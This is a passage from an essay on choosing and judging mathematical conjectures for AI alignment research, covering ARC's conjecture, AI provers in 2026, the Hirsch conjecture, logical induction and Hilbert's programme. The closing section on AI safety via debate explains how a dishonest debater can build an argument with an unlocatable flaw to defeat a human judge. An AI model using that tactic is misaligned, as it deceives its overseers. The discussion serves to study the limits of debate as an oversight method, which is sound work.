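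This excludes the most obvious kind of counterexample. Suppose a mathematician publishes an efficient recipe that produces one strange circuit with property P for each n. The recipe and the number n together make a program of perhaps a few thousand bits. V accepts every circuit in the family that is much longer than that program, and it can store a list of the others. If the recipe runs too slowly for V, a verifier with a larger polynomial time limit will accept the same circuits.

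Cryptography doesn't easily provide a counterexample. Someone could take a simple circuit with property P and scramble it with a secret key until nobody can see why it has the property. But V can be given the simple circuit, the key and the scrambling program as advice, provided that together they are shorter than the scrambled circuit and the program runs quickly. A cryptographic counterexample would therefore need about as much randomness as there is information in the scrambled circuit.

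Without the time limit, ARC's conjecture would be easy to prove. A program could test every circuit of a given size for property P and print, say, the 5,000th one that has it. Because the property is rare, a large circuit's position in the list of circuits that have it takes fewer bits to write than the circuit itself, so every large circuit with the property has a short description. But the search takes exponential time, so V would stop it long before it printed anything.

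V also illustrates what ARC meant when it said the conjecture might be true for unsatisfying reasons. A program that prints a circuit can be excellent advice for V without explaining why the circuit has property P.

ARC replied to its reader that the objection covers only constructive refutations, since someone could still prove that every verifier misses some circuit with property P without identifying the circuit. That is true, and such a proof would also avoid the obstacle of short descriptions, but it would still have to prove that P ≠ NP.

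### An outsider's attempts

Alek Westover's notes *refuting NCP*, published under the name awestover, show how hard it is to find even a candidate. Westover expects the principle to hold for "dumb reasons" in "squishy systems", meaning roughly compressible ones, and to fail in general. V supports the first expectation, since it accepts compressible circuits for a trivial reason.

One of his ideas used random logical formulas, which seem to supply many facts without short reasons. With enough clauses, such a formula almost certainly has no solution, and known methods usually need exponentially long proofs to show this. But a simple count already predicts this lack of solutions, so there is no coincidence to explain.

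He also considered graphs with a planted clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another and too numerous to have arisen by chance. The obvious advice is a list of those points. He dropped a version about graphs with too many triangles for a similar reason, noting that it had "NP vibes not coNP vibes". A list of triangles proves that there are many. A promising candidate has to claim that something never happens, which a list of examples can't prove.

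These are informal notes by one person, who set the last problem aside because he thought it probably wouldn't help refute the principle. His failure to refute the principle is only slight evidence that it is true, because he tried only a few of the possible routes. But the next person to try can use the notes to skip those routes.

### Evidence that could arrive sooner

A researcher who can't wait for a proof or refutation can look for weaker evidence. The strongest kind would be a conditional refutation, a proof that the conjecture is false if an unproved assumption holds.

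The group in the earlier example gives the informal claim a credence of 0.5 and the loosely fitting formal statement a credence of 0.7. Suppose somebody proves that the statement is false if a certain cryptographic assumption is true. The group gives the assumption a credence of 0.9 and has until now treated it as unrelated to the statement and the claim. Ruling out the case where the assumption and the statement are both true leaves a credence of 0.19 in the statement and 0.73 in the assumption. The group's credence in the informal claim falls to about 0.26, which is below 1/3, so the group leaves. With these payoffs, it would have left for any such assumption to which it gave a credence above about 0.77.

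Any assumption that implies ARC's conjecture is false must also imply that P ≠ NP. That isn't much of a restriction, because the usual assumptions in cryptography imply it too. De Bona's amplification argument is the closest so far to a conditional refutation, but it needs an assumption he invented for the purpose.

People can also be wrong about assumptions they have relied on for decades. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI says it has disproved the widely believed Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that 3Sat takes exponential time. Three complexity theorists, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are leading a review of the proof. If the proof is correct, results that depend on the hypothesis lose their support, including the earlier advice that anyone trying to prove the unique games conjecture can skip translations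 that keep the puzzles small.

ARC thinks people could realistically find a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody could ever prove that it does. Others could then attack the verifier by looking for a circuit with property P that it misses. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of breaking a bad candidate within a year. If a candidate survives the year, the odds that it is good double, so a credence of 50% becomes 67%.

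Attacks are hard to construct, however, because the attackers must know that their circuit has property P. Usually they will know because they built it that way, in which case the construction is itself a reason why P holds. They could instead check every relevant input by computer. At n = 16 there are about 4.3 billion, which is feasible, but someone must first find a circuit worth checking. Even a successful attack wouldn't be decisive, since ARC could patch the verifier. A long series of unrelated patches would be more worrying than any single failure.

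Experiments on small circuits take less effort. ARC ran some on circuits where the reason for property P was obvious, but those circuits were shallow, so the results deserve little weight. A better experiment might start with a deep random circuit at n = 16, where about 65,536 inputs break property P, and change one gate at a time to reduce that number. The search may well get stuck long before zero, but if it reached zero, researchers could look for the reason property P holds in a circuit that nobody had designed, which is closer to the situation with a trained network.

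Researchers could also try to settle a special case, but they can only hope to prove it, because refuting the conjecture for some restricted kind of circuit would refute it in general and so imply P ≠ NP, as before. The proof for triangles shows that proving a special case may teach researchers little.

The way to bring a refutation within reach is to set a tighter limit than polynomial time. Suppose the conjecture required a verifier that runs in linear time. NP = coNP guarantees only a polynomial-time verifier, so step 2 of the derivation no longer gives what the conjecture asks for, and someone could refute this version without settling P versus NP. The drawback is that the refutation might show only that explanations take slightly longer than linear time to check. (ARC's later matching sampling principle also compares costs on this finer scale.)

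### Which question to try first

A group with several questions needs to decide what order to work on them in. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to start with the easy parts of a project and often had to scrap the whole plan when he reached the hard part. He now recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time.

For a plan whose steps must all succeed, he treats failure as something that may strike at any moment while a person works on a step. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

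λ = ln(1/p) / T,

and the step with the highest rate goes first. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The rates are 0.0035 and 0.0038 per minute, so the hard task narrowly comes first.

The best order depends on when people learn that a task has failed. If they learn only when they finish it, the easy task should come first, because doing it first has a 10% chance of saving the hard task's 240 minutes, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first has a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 on average. Mathematics probably falls between this case and the one where failure shows early, since an attempted proof can fail on the first afternoon or after a year.

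The formula counts only failures, so it suits one-sided conjectures whose refutation would end a plan. If either a proof or a refutation would matter, a group can multiply the value of the answer by the chance of getting it and divide by the time required. Suppose ARC's full conjecture is worth 2.5, and two years of work have a 2% chance of settling it. Its score is about 0.002 per month. A special case with a loose fit, worth 0.65 and with a 50% chance of an answer in three months, scores 0.11 per month, about 50 times as much. These figures are invented, as Steinhardt says his are, but the gap is large enough that the special case would still score higher if the estimates were well off.

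Steinhardt also advises people to look for easily obtained information about a task before they try to complete it. Working through the five steps from ARC's conjecture to P ≠ NP is an example, because it takes an afternoon at most and could save years. His evidence is mainly his own experience. After more than a year of little progress, he began completing a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed.

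### What AI provers changed in 2026

Any estimate of how long an answer will take must now allow for AI systems that do research mathematics. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n others using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never folds or crushes space near any point, and the conjecture was that some polynomial map then reverses it. Alpöge's counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

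(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) describes a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. The map has no inverse, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

A patient reader can check those three points by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks everything in Isabelle, software that verifies each step of a proof, and extends the result to every dimension above three. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

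The Jacobian conjecture was a good target because a formula short enough for a social media post could refute it. No single circuit can refute ARC's conjecture, because some verifier has that circuit on a built-in list. A model good at finding unusual mathematical objects would be more useful to ARC for proposing verifiers, or for finding circuits on which a proposed verifier fails.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others,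 and that about 42% of the main results have a machine-checkable version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

One manuscript is a proof of the unique games conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is "pretty sure" that it is correct because it comes with a certificate in Lean, another proof-checking language, but hardly anyone appears to have understood it yet. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. She also noticed that the release includes direct proofs of the limits for max-cut and similar problems. If those proofs are right, the 87.8% limit and the other consequences that made the conjecture important no longer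 depend on it.

Experts had little warning. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that Dor Minzer, who had helped prove the 2-to-2 games theorem, first heard rumours of an AI proof on 11 September and thought they were a joke. A group that had expected no answer to such a conjecture for decades would have had less than a month to revise its plans.

No alignment conjecture seems to have been settled this way, and neither has P versus NP. After the autumn of 2026, it would be rash to assume that a proof of P ≠ NP is decades away. But if a conjecture is independent of ZFC, even a better prover won't find a proof from those axioms, because none exists.

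### When answers are cheap

Conjectures that do have reachable answers have become much cheaper to attempt. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens. At such prices, a group might as well submit every precise question it has. Most of the remaining work is thinking of questions whose answers would matter and stating them properly.

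That may overstate the change. If each family in the October release answered one problem, the model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems posed, and OpenAI chose those problems. A new alignment conjecture might be easier than a famous old problem because nobody has tried the simple ideas. It might also be too vague to submit, and a prover does not help with the claims that alignment researchers find hardest to state.

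Automated provers should at least help researchers word their conjectures. A group could now ask a model for the quickest proof and the quickest refutation of each draft, rather than look for trivial proofs by hand, and publish the conjecture only if neither relies on a loophole in the wording.

Some mathematicians complain that an answer without an explanation teaches little. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Andrew Blumberg asks whether anyone would care if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet that read "Cancer can be cured." Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, wanted "to be able to tell a story" about the counterexample.

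The explanation took only a few days. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), first shows why the formula looks miraculous. About 1,299 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He then explains the formula geometrically, starting from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same point. Near any one of those three points, the roots stay far enough apart to tell which belongs to the linear part, so the map is locally invertible.

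This is also slight evidence for Gowers's principle, since an apparently outrageous coincidence turned out to have a reason. Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one remaining step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which terms appear in the formula but leave the coefficients as an open problem.

A group that completely trusted its formal statement to capture the question it cares about could make its decision from an oracle's bare yes or no. If the statement fits the question only loosely, the explanation matters much more, because the group needs to see whether the result depends on a trick.

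Even if nobody can read a proof, someone has to check that its formal statement matches the intended problem. When OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of Yang–Mills theory are mathematically sound, five physicists checked that its Lean code corresponded to the real problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result in November, though they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. ARC's conjecture would need the same care, because a prover given the present wording for every n could simply return the count of 576 gates at n = 1, with a valid certificate.

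## Conjectures whose answer leaves an agenda unchanged

When answers take little effort to get, researchers can easily end up settling conjectures that no plan depends on. Even a precise, difficult conjecture can be solved without changing the plans of anyone who seemed to have a stake in it. This can happen for at least five reasons, and a proposer can test for each before anyone starts on the mathematics.

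| Why the answer changes nothing | Test |
|---|---|
| The exact figure doesn't matter for the intended use | Make the figure ten times worse and see if the plan still works |
| The setting is too simple | Name the feature that makes the real claim doubtful, and check that the simple setting has it |
| The plan works, or fails, either way | Look for a known result that already secures the goal or blocks the route |
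| People have already assumed the answer | Ask which current projects would make no sense if the answer were different |
| The obstacle lies in another claim | Suppose a proof arrives tomorrow, and name the next thing that stops the work |

A conjecture from geometry, together with its variants, provides an example of each.

### The Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a square or a cube. Its facets are its sides (a cube has six), and its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners furthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a d-dimensional polytope with n facets has a diameter of at most n − d. A cube reaches this limit, since 6 − 3 = 3 and the shortest path between opposite corners has three edges.

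Hirsch was interested in linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to linear constraints. The constraints define a polytope, and one of its corners gives the maximum. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges, increasing the quantity as it goes. A pivot rule determines which edge it follows. Most known rules take exponentially many steps, or nearly so, on some problems, and researchers have long wanted one that never needs more than polynomially many. Since no rule can take fewer steps than the shortest path, such a rule can exist only if diameters grow polynomially.

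Hirsch's exact bound is much stronger than a polynomial pivot rule requires. A bound of 10(n − d) or n² would leave just as much hope for such a rule.

Santos (2010), in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture*, described a polytope that breaks the bound. It has dimension 43 and 86 facets, so its diameter should be at most 43, but it is at least 44. Santos started from a spindle, a polytope with two corners such that every facet touches exactly one of them. His spindle had five dimensions and 48 facets, and the shortest walk between those corners took six edges. He then repeatedly added one dimension and one facet in a way that made the walk at least one edge longer each time. Hirsch's bound, the number of facets minus the dimension, stayed at 43 throughout. After 38 rounds the dimension was 43 and the walk took at least 44 edges. The method can't go further, because it works only while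 the polytope has more than twice as many facets as dimensions.

Santos wrote that his techniques leave the underlying problem of how large a polytope's diameter can be "almost as open as it was before". The best general upper bound at the time, for a polytope of dimension d with n facets, was n to the power (log₂ d + 1), which is about 2.7 trillion for his polytope's 43 dimensions and 86 facets. The 43-dimensional cube also has 86 facets, and its diameter is 43. So for polytopes of this size, his discovery only raised the lower bound on the largest possible diameter from 43 to 44, and left the upper bound at about 2.7 trillion.

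Later work narrowed the range without settling what matters for pivot rules. A 2014 bound reduces the 2.7 trillion to about 730 million. *A Curved-Path Refinement of the Kalai–Kleitman Diameter Bound* (Liu, Ge and Ye, 2026) lowered the general bound again, but that bound still grows faster than any polynomial. The counterexamples known before November 2026 exceeded Hirsch's bound by only about 5%.

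Mathematicians had already seen the exact bound refuted once and kept working on the conjecture. Dantzig's statement of it also covered unbounded polyhedra. *Who Solved the Hirsch Conjecture?* (2012) recounts how Victor Klee and David Walkup refuted that statement in 1967, using a four-dimensional polyhedron with eight facets and a diameter of five. Researchers then kept the name but applied it only to bounded polyhedra, called polytopes.

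The 2010 refutation did redirect geometers. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then shifted to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which some polynomial in n and d bounds every diameter. That was already the relevant question for anyone designing pivot rules.

### What the polynomial version could decide

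The polynomial conjecture passes the test about exact figures, and a refutation would end the search for a pivot rule that is polynomial on every polytope. A proof would have changed much less. *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must Be Completely Incoherent* (Black and Xue, 2026) reported a broad consensus that the conjecture should be true, partly because of an enormous amount of computational evidence, though Huiberts remembers opinion as more divided. Even doubters looking for a polynomial pivot rule had to proceed as if short paths existed, since the search would otherwise be pointless, and they would have kept looking after a proof.

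In November 2026 OpenAI claimed to have refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, contrary to the assumed answer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that an unnamed internal model produced the refutation and that software has checked the proof, but that it had not yet been peer reviewed. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) accepted the result in the title of *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Assuming that a conjecture is true is therefore a poor reason to ignore it altogether, although a proof would have little value because it can only slightly raise a plan's chances of success when its proponents already believe the claim.

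Even the refutation's effect depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to solve linear programs in polynomial time has for decades been able to use algorithms by Leonid Khachiyan and Narendra Karmarkar, which don't walk along edges. Someone who wants a method that is fast in practice already has the simplex method, which usually takes only a small multiple of m steps on a problem with m equality constraints. These algorithms work whether the conjecture is true or false.

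Stephen Smale's list of mathematical problems for the 21st century includes a harder goal: a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints but not on how many digits the numbers have. A polynomial pivot rule would provide one. According to Faisal, OpenAI claimed such an algorithm in the same batch of papers as the refutation. If both claims are correct, Smale's problem has a positive answer even though one of the best-known approaches to it cannot work.

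There was also a way around large diameters. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (2025) mentions a known result that every polyhedron has a similar one with a small diameter, so that a strongly polynomial simplex algorithm for polyhedra with small diameters would already solve Smale's problem. The difficulty is in finding the short path, and a proof that it exists doesn't help much with that. It is NP-hard even to approximate the length of the shortest path that improves at every step. A plan to follow nearly shortest paths therefore runs into trouble however small the diameter is. (ARC's plan has the same gap between the existence of suitable advice and an affordable way to find it.)

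### Simpler settings

Mathematicians have settled several easier variants of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but Black and Xue point out that the paths in these variants differ fundamentally from those along the edges of a polytope. Some abstract objects built from triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents have long paths because their whole graph is a single path. In a polytope of dimension 43, every corner has at least 43 edges, and the question is whether having that many choices guarantees a short path.

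Other variants let the path leave the edges and cross the interior. Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved a strongly polynomial bound for one of them, called circuit diameter. Another, which concerns a different family of algorithms, turned out to be false. These answers point in opposite directions, so they could hardly both be good guides to the original. If OpenAI's refutation is correct, anyone who took Natura's theorem as encouragement drew the wrong conclusion from it. The doubtful feature of the original was that the path must stay on the edges, and circuit diameter removes that feature. (ARC's triangle-counting version had a similar fault, because every outrageous count had the same simple kind of explanation.)

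A restricted version of a conjecture can still guide research if the restriction matches a method people use. The shadow simplex method chooses its path by gradually changing the quantity to be maximised and following the best corner as it moves. Black and Xue write that essentially all the strongest positive results about finding short paths use this method. They asked whether there is always a short path of a closely related kind, called coherent, and proved that there isn't. For every d of at least 3, they constructed a polytope of dimension d + 1 with (2d + 1)(d + 1) + 1 facets on which, for one choice of quantity, every coherent path from the minimum to the maximum has at least 2^(d−1) − 1 edges. For d = 20, the polytope has 862 facets and every such path has more than half a million edges.

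This left the polynomial conjecture open, since a short path of some other kind might exist. But it showed that the field's most successful tool would not be enough by itself to prove the conjecture. A group choosing a special case should prefer one like this, where a negative answer rules out a method its members plan to use.

### Logical induction and its aftermath

The work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, is a less clear-cut case. One of the problems it studied was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to statements that logic settles but that one hasn't had time to work out. A person may know exactly which program a computer is running to calculate π and still not know whether the 87,653rd digit is odd. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires anyone who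 is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally certain of every mathematical truth.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a partial solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Nobody had posed the problem as a single conjecture, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory answer. Researchers had drawn up lists of properties that a good reasoner should have, and the closest thing to a conjecture was that one computable method could have many of them at once. Something like this could conceivably have been refuted, since an earlier result had shown that no program could even approximate one method proposed in 2013.

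Garrabrant and colleagues treat every mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A share's market price is the statement's probability, and the traders are polynomial-time programs that look for inconsistent prices. Suppose a share in some statement costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar, without knowing what the statement means. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, and they give an algorithm for setting prices that meets this condition.

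Many of the desired properties follow. In the limit, the prices are logically consistent. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign about 10% probability to a late digit being 7. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. A sentence that says its own price is below 50 cents could make this impossible, because no price would be stable if traders bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above. The method avoids this problem by requiring traders to vary their orders continuously with the price.

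Garrabrant and colleagues were frank that the algorithm is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", but they expected the result to be useful in several ways:

- Theorists in economics, game theory and AI could use it immediately in place of models that assume perfect logical knowledge.
- Programmers might derive practical methods from it, as they had from Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction.
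- AI scientists might obtain guarantees about systems that reason about themselves by relating them to an ideal algorithm with known good behaviour.
- Logicians could use it to study when a reasoner can trust its own future beliefs.

They also named four problems that remained wide open. The algorithm can't direct its computation toward the statements that matter for a decision. It offers no guarantee of sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. It can't invent scientific theories except by brute force, and it is far too slow to use. The second problem is particularly relevant to alignment because an agent choosing between actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, although its own program already determines which it will take. Two MIRI researchers had argued in 2015 that this kind of reasoning is central to designing robust decision-making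 algorithms. The theorem solved part of logical uncertainty, but much of the obstacle to designing such algorithms lay outside that part.

MIRI still considered the subject open, and its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists logical uncertainty as a central example in one of five research categories. But in 2017 MIRI had also begun new research directions, which involved building software to test its researchers' intuitions. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, says it did so because good engineers could contribute to the new work, whereas the older theory needed an unusual kind of mathematician, because MIRI had more money, and because it had to hurry as AI was advancing quickly. He says the older theoretical work would continue in parallel.

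Soares doesn't list the success of logical induction or its impracticality as a reason for the change. Some of the new ideas also predate the theorem. He traces a predecessor of the new work to about three years earlier, and says at least one direction was inspired by approaches he was considering in 2015. The documents therefore don't support the story that MIRI solved its problem, found the solution useless and moved on, but they don't rule out that the theorem influenced the decision in some way nobody wrote down.

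The next change had a different cause. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports limited progress on the directions begun in 2017 and says that the institute's research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In a statement quoted in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a forum summary, Soares said the 2017 directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep focusing on them. This judgement concerned the newer programme, not logical induction. By 2024 the institute was turning towards policy and outreach. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed this because technical work seemed too slow to keep up with AI, though MIRI's reasons may have been different.

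Logical induction succeeded by Soares's own standard. He writes that theories like it have no practical relevance to machine-learning researchers and aren't supposed to, because their point is "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. A few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, so this was a real achievement. But deconfusion is an awkward basis for choosing what to research, because almost any good theorem makes somebody less confused, and Soares concedes that outsiders have to judge such progress mostly from abstract arguments. Without a record of what MIRI would have done after an impossibility proof, we can't tell whether the problem was two-sided for it.

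### When by-products are a good enough reason

A conjecture whose answer would not change the research agenda can still be worth working on, because a sharp statement can attract people whom a vague research goal would not. Santos recalls that the one time he met Klee, at a seminar, Klee asked him why he didn't try to disprove the Hirsch conjecture. Santos announced a counterexample in 2010. Later that year, Kalai hosted an online collaboration on the polynomial version, and the dissertation *Geometric Combinatorics of Transportation Polytopes and the Behavior of the Simplex Method* (2010) credits the collaboration with renewing interest in that version.

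Solving such a conjecture can also produce a method. Santos and two colleagues soon applied his construction to a smaller spindle and got a counterexample in dimension 20. According to Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*, DeepMind used the same idea in 2025 to reach dimension 19. Neither result made the violations much larger, so the method produced new counterexamples without bringing the polynomial question closer to an answer. Epoch AI now uses dimension 4 as a test problem for AI systems because it hopes a solution there will need a new idea. It accepts the risk that the conjecture is true in that dimension and no counterexample exists.

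A constructive proof of an expected result can still supply an object, such as an algorithm, whose value depends on who can use it. Santos's first counterexample probably has about 2⁴⁰ corners, and computing their coordinates seemed out of reach. The 20-dimensional counterexample has 36,442 corners, and researchers have computed their coordinates. Theorists can use the logical induction algorithm in their models, but engineers can't run it. Garrabrant and colleagues described an experiment that might have narrowed this gap by choosing a limited subject, allowing only very fast traders and approximating prices with gradient descent, but they left open whether it would work.

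A result may matter later for reasons nobody foresaw, and this benefit is the hardest to assess. For example, the idea in Solomonoff's theory of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. In alignment, unforeseen uses can also do harm. Soares cited the history of results finding unexpected uses as a reason to keep most of MIRI's new results private, because insights about alignment might turn out to make AI more capable.

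These benefits are a weaker reason to work on a conjecture that decides nothing than they seem, because conjectures that do decide something produce them too. A student can learn as much from a special case that might change the group's plans as from one that can't. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, a special case was worth 0.65 and had a 50% chance of an answer within three months, so its expected value for the group's decisions was about 0.33. To be a better use of the same three months, a conjecture that decides nothing would need by-products worth about 0.33 more than those of the special case. That is plausible when the decisive claims are still too vague to state or too hard for a newcomer, but less plausible when an experienced group has a decisive question available and prefers a tidier one.

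The by-products of working on a conjecture become an excuse when people mention them only after the answer has changed nothing. They are also less useful to a group with a deadline, as MIRI believed it had. People learn from the mathematics they do themselves, so if an AI prover settles a conjecture and nobody studies the proof, the work trains no one.

### A checklist for proposers and funders

1. Name a person or group that would change its work after a proof, and one that would do so after a refutation. If no one fits either description, treat the conjecture as one that decides nothing.
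2. Run the five tests in the table at the start. If the exact figure is irrelevant, ask for the weakest bound that would still be useful. If the obstacle lies in another claim, consider funding work on that claim first.
3. If the case rests on by-products, write down before the work starts which ones to expect and who will use them.
4. Compare the proposal with the best available conjecture that would decide something, and count only the by-products that the other one wouldn't produce.
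5. If the aim is to train people, make sure that people do the work. If the aim is a usable object, ask for a constructive proof and a limit on running time.
6. Set a date for checking whether the promised by-products have appeared, and ask someone outside the project to judge.

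## What researchers did when an answer arrived

A table of outcomes records what people intend to do, which may differ from what they do once they have an answer. Four groups have received a full or partial answer about a claim their work depended on: the mathematicians who followed David Hilbert, the theorists who study AI debate, the researchers who developed a theory of concepts called natural latents, and a Google DeepMind team trying to interpret language models.

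All four left good records of what they had hoped for, and people who keep such records may be better than average at changing course. The cases show how a group can respond, but with only four, all of them selected, we can't estimate how often groups respond well or whether changing course usually helps.

### Hilbert's programme after Gödel

Around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in the early theory of infinite sets, and some of them wanted to restrict reasoning about infinity. Hilbert wanted to keep this reasoning and show that it was safe. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* (Zach 2005) describes the plan he proposed in 1921. Mathematicians would write classical mathematics as systems of axioms, then prove that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. The proof would use only "finitary" methods, which deal with concrete objects such as strings of symbols, so even a sceptic about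 infinity would have to accept it.

Hilbert's plan depended on the existence of a proof of this kind, and he was confident that one existed. In September 1930 he ended a lecture in Königsberg with the words "We must know, we will know." The day before, at a conference in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced the first of two theorems that most logicians think showed the plan was impossible.

Gödel published the theorems in 1931. They apply to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. The first is that some statement in the system's language has neither a proof nor a refutation from the axioms. The second is that the system can't prove its own consistency. Ordinary arithmetic appears to contain every finitary method, so finitary methods can't prove arithmetic consistent, let alone the rest of classical mathematics. According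 to Zach, Gödel found the theorems while trying to carry out part of Hilbert's plan, a consistency proof for analysis (the theory of the real numbers).

Experts who understood Gödel's theorems drew different conclusions about Hilbert's programme. John von Neumann, who had worked on the programme, wrote in 1931 that Gödel had shown it could not be carried out, and he largely stopped working on foundations. Gödel was more cautious at first, and allowed that there might be finitary proofs that the formal system couldn't express. Hilbert wrote in 1934 that it was a mistake to think his proof theory had failed, and that harder consistency proofs only required a sharper use of the finitary standpoint.

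Gerhard Gentzen instead changed the methods allowed in the proof. In 1936 he proved that arithmetic is consistent by assigning to each proof an ordinal, a kind of number that continues counting past the finite ones. In a later version of the argument, he showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would make the ordinals decrease forever, which is as impossible for ordinals as it is for positive whole numbers, so no proof of a contradiction exists. Gentzen's steps are finitary except for the claim that ordinals can't decrease forever, which he needed for all ordinals up to one called ε₀. By Gödel's second theorem, arithmetic can't prove this claim, so Gentzen had to assume more than Hilbert had wanted to.

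Logicians have since asked which extra assumptions are enough to justify which parts of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, these "relativized" programmes have been central to proof theory since Gentzen. The search for consistency proofs led Gentzen to natural deduction and the sequent calculus, two ways of writing proofs that logicians still use. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* notes that most people take it for granted that the second theorem ended Hilbert's programme, but some question this. Either way, mainly the mathematics survived, since someone who distrusts infinite sets may not find induction up to ε₀ very reassuring.

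### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

The plan to supervise AI systems through debate, for which researchers later sketched a safety case, has had a less final setback. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the plan. The debaters split a large claim into smaller ones, choose one to dispute, and repeat until the human judge can check what remains. In theory, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP and probably much more. But perfect play could require unlimited computing power.

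In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions. They had hoped that debate could verify any claim supported by a humanly understandable argument, even one far too large for anyone to read. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that nobody could locate.

To build one, the debater starts with a wrong answer and looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument almost certainly contains false claims, but neither debater knows which ones they are. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

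Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with the number RSA-2048, which nobody has factorised. The honest debater claims that it has prime factors smaller than itself, citing a test that can detect this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. If the honest debater says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

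Barnes and Christiano had no solution, so they narrowed their claim. They now thought people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it had many flaws. They also thought many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what models learn from data without verifying it through debate.

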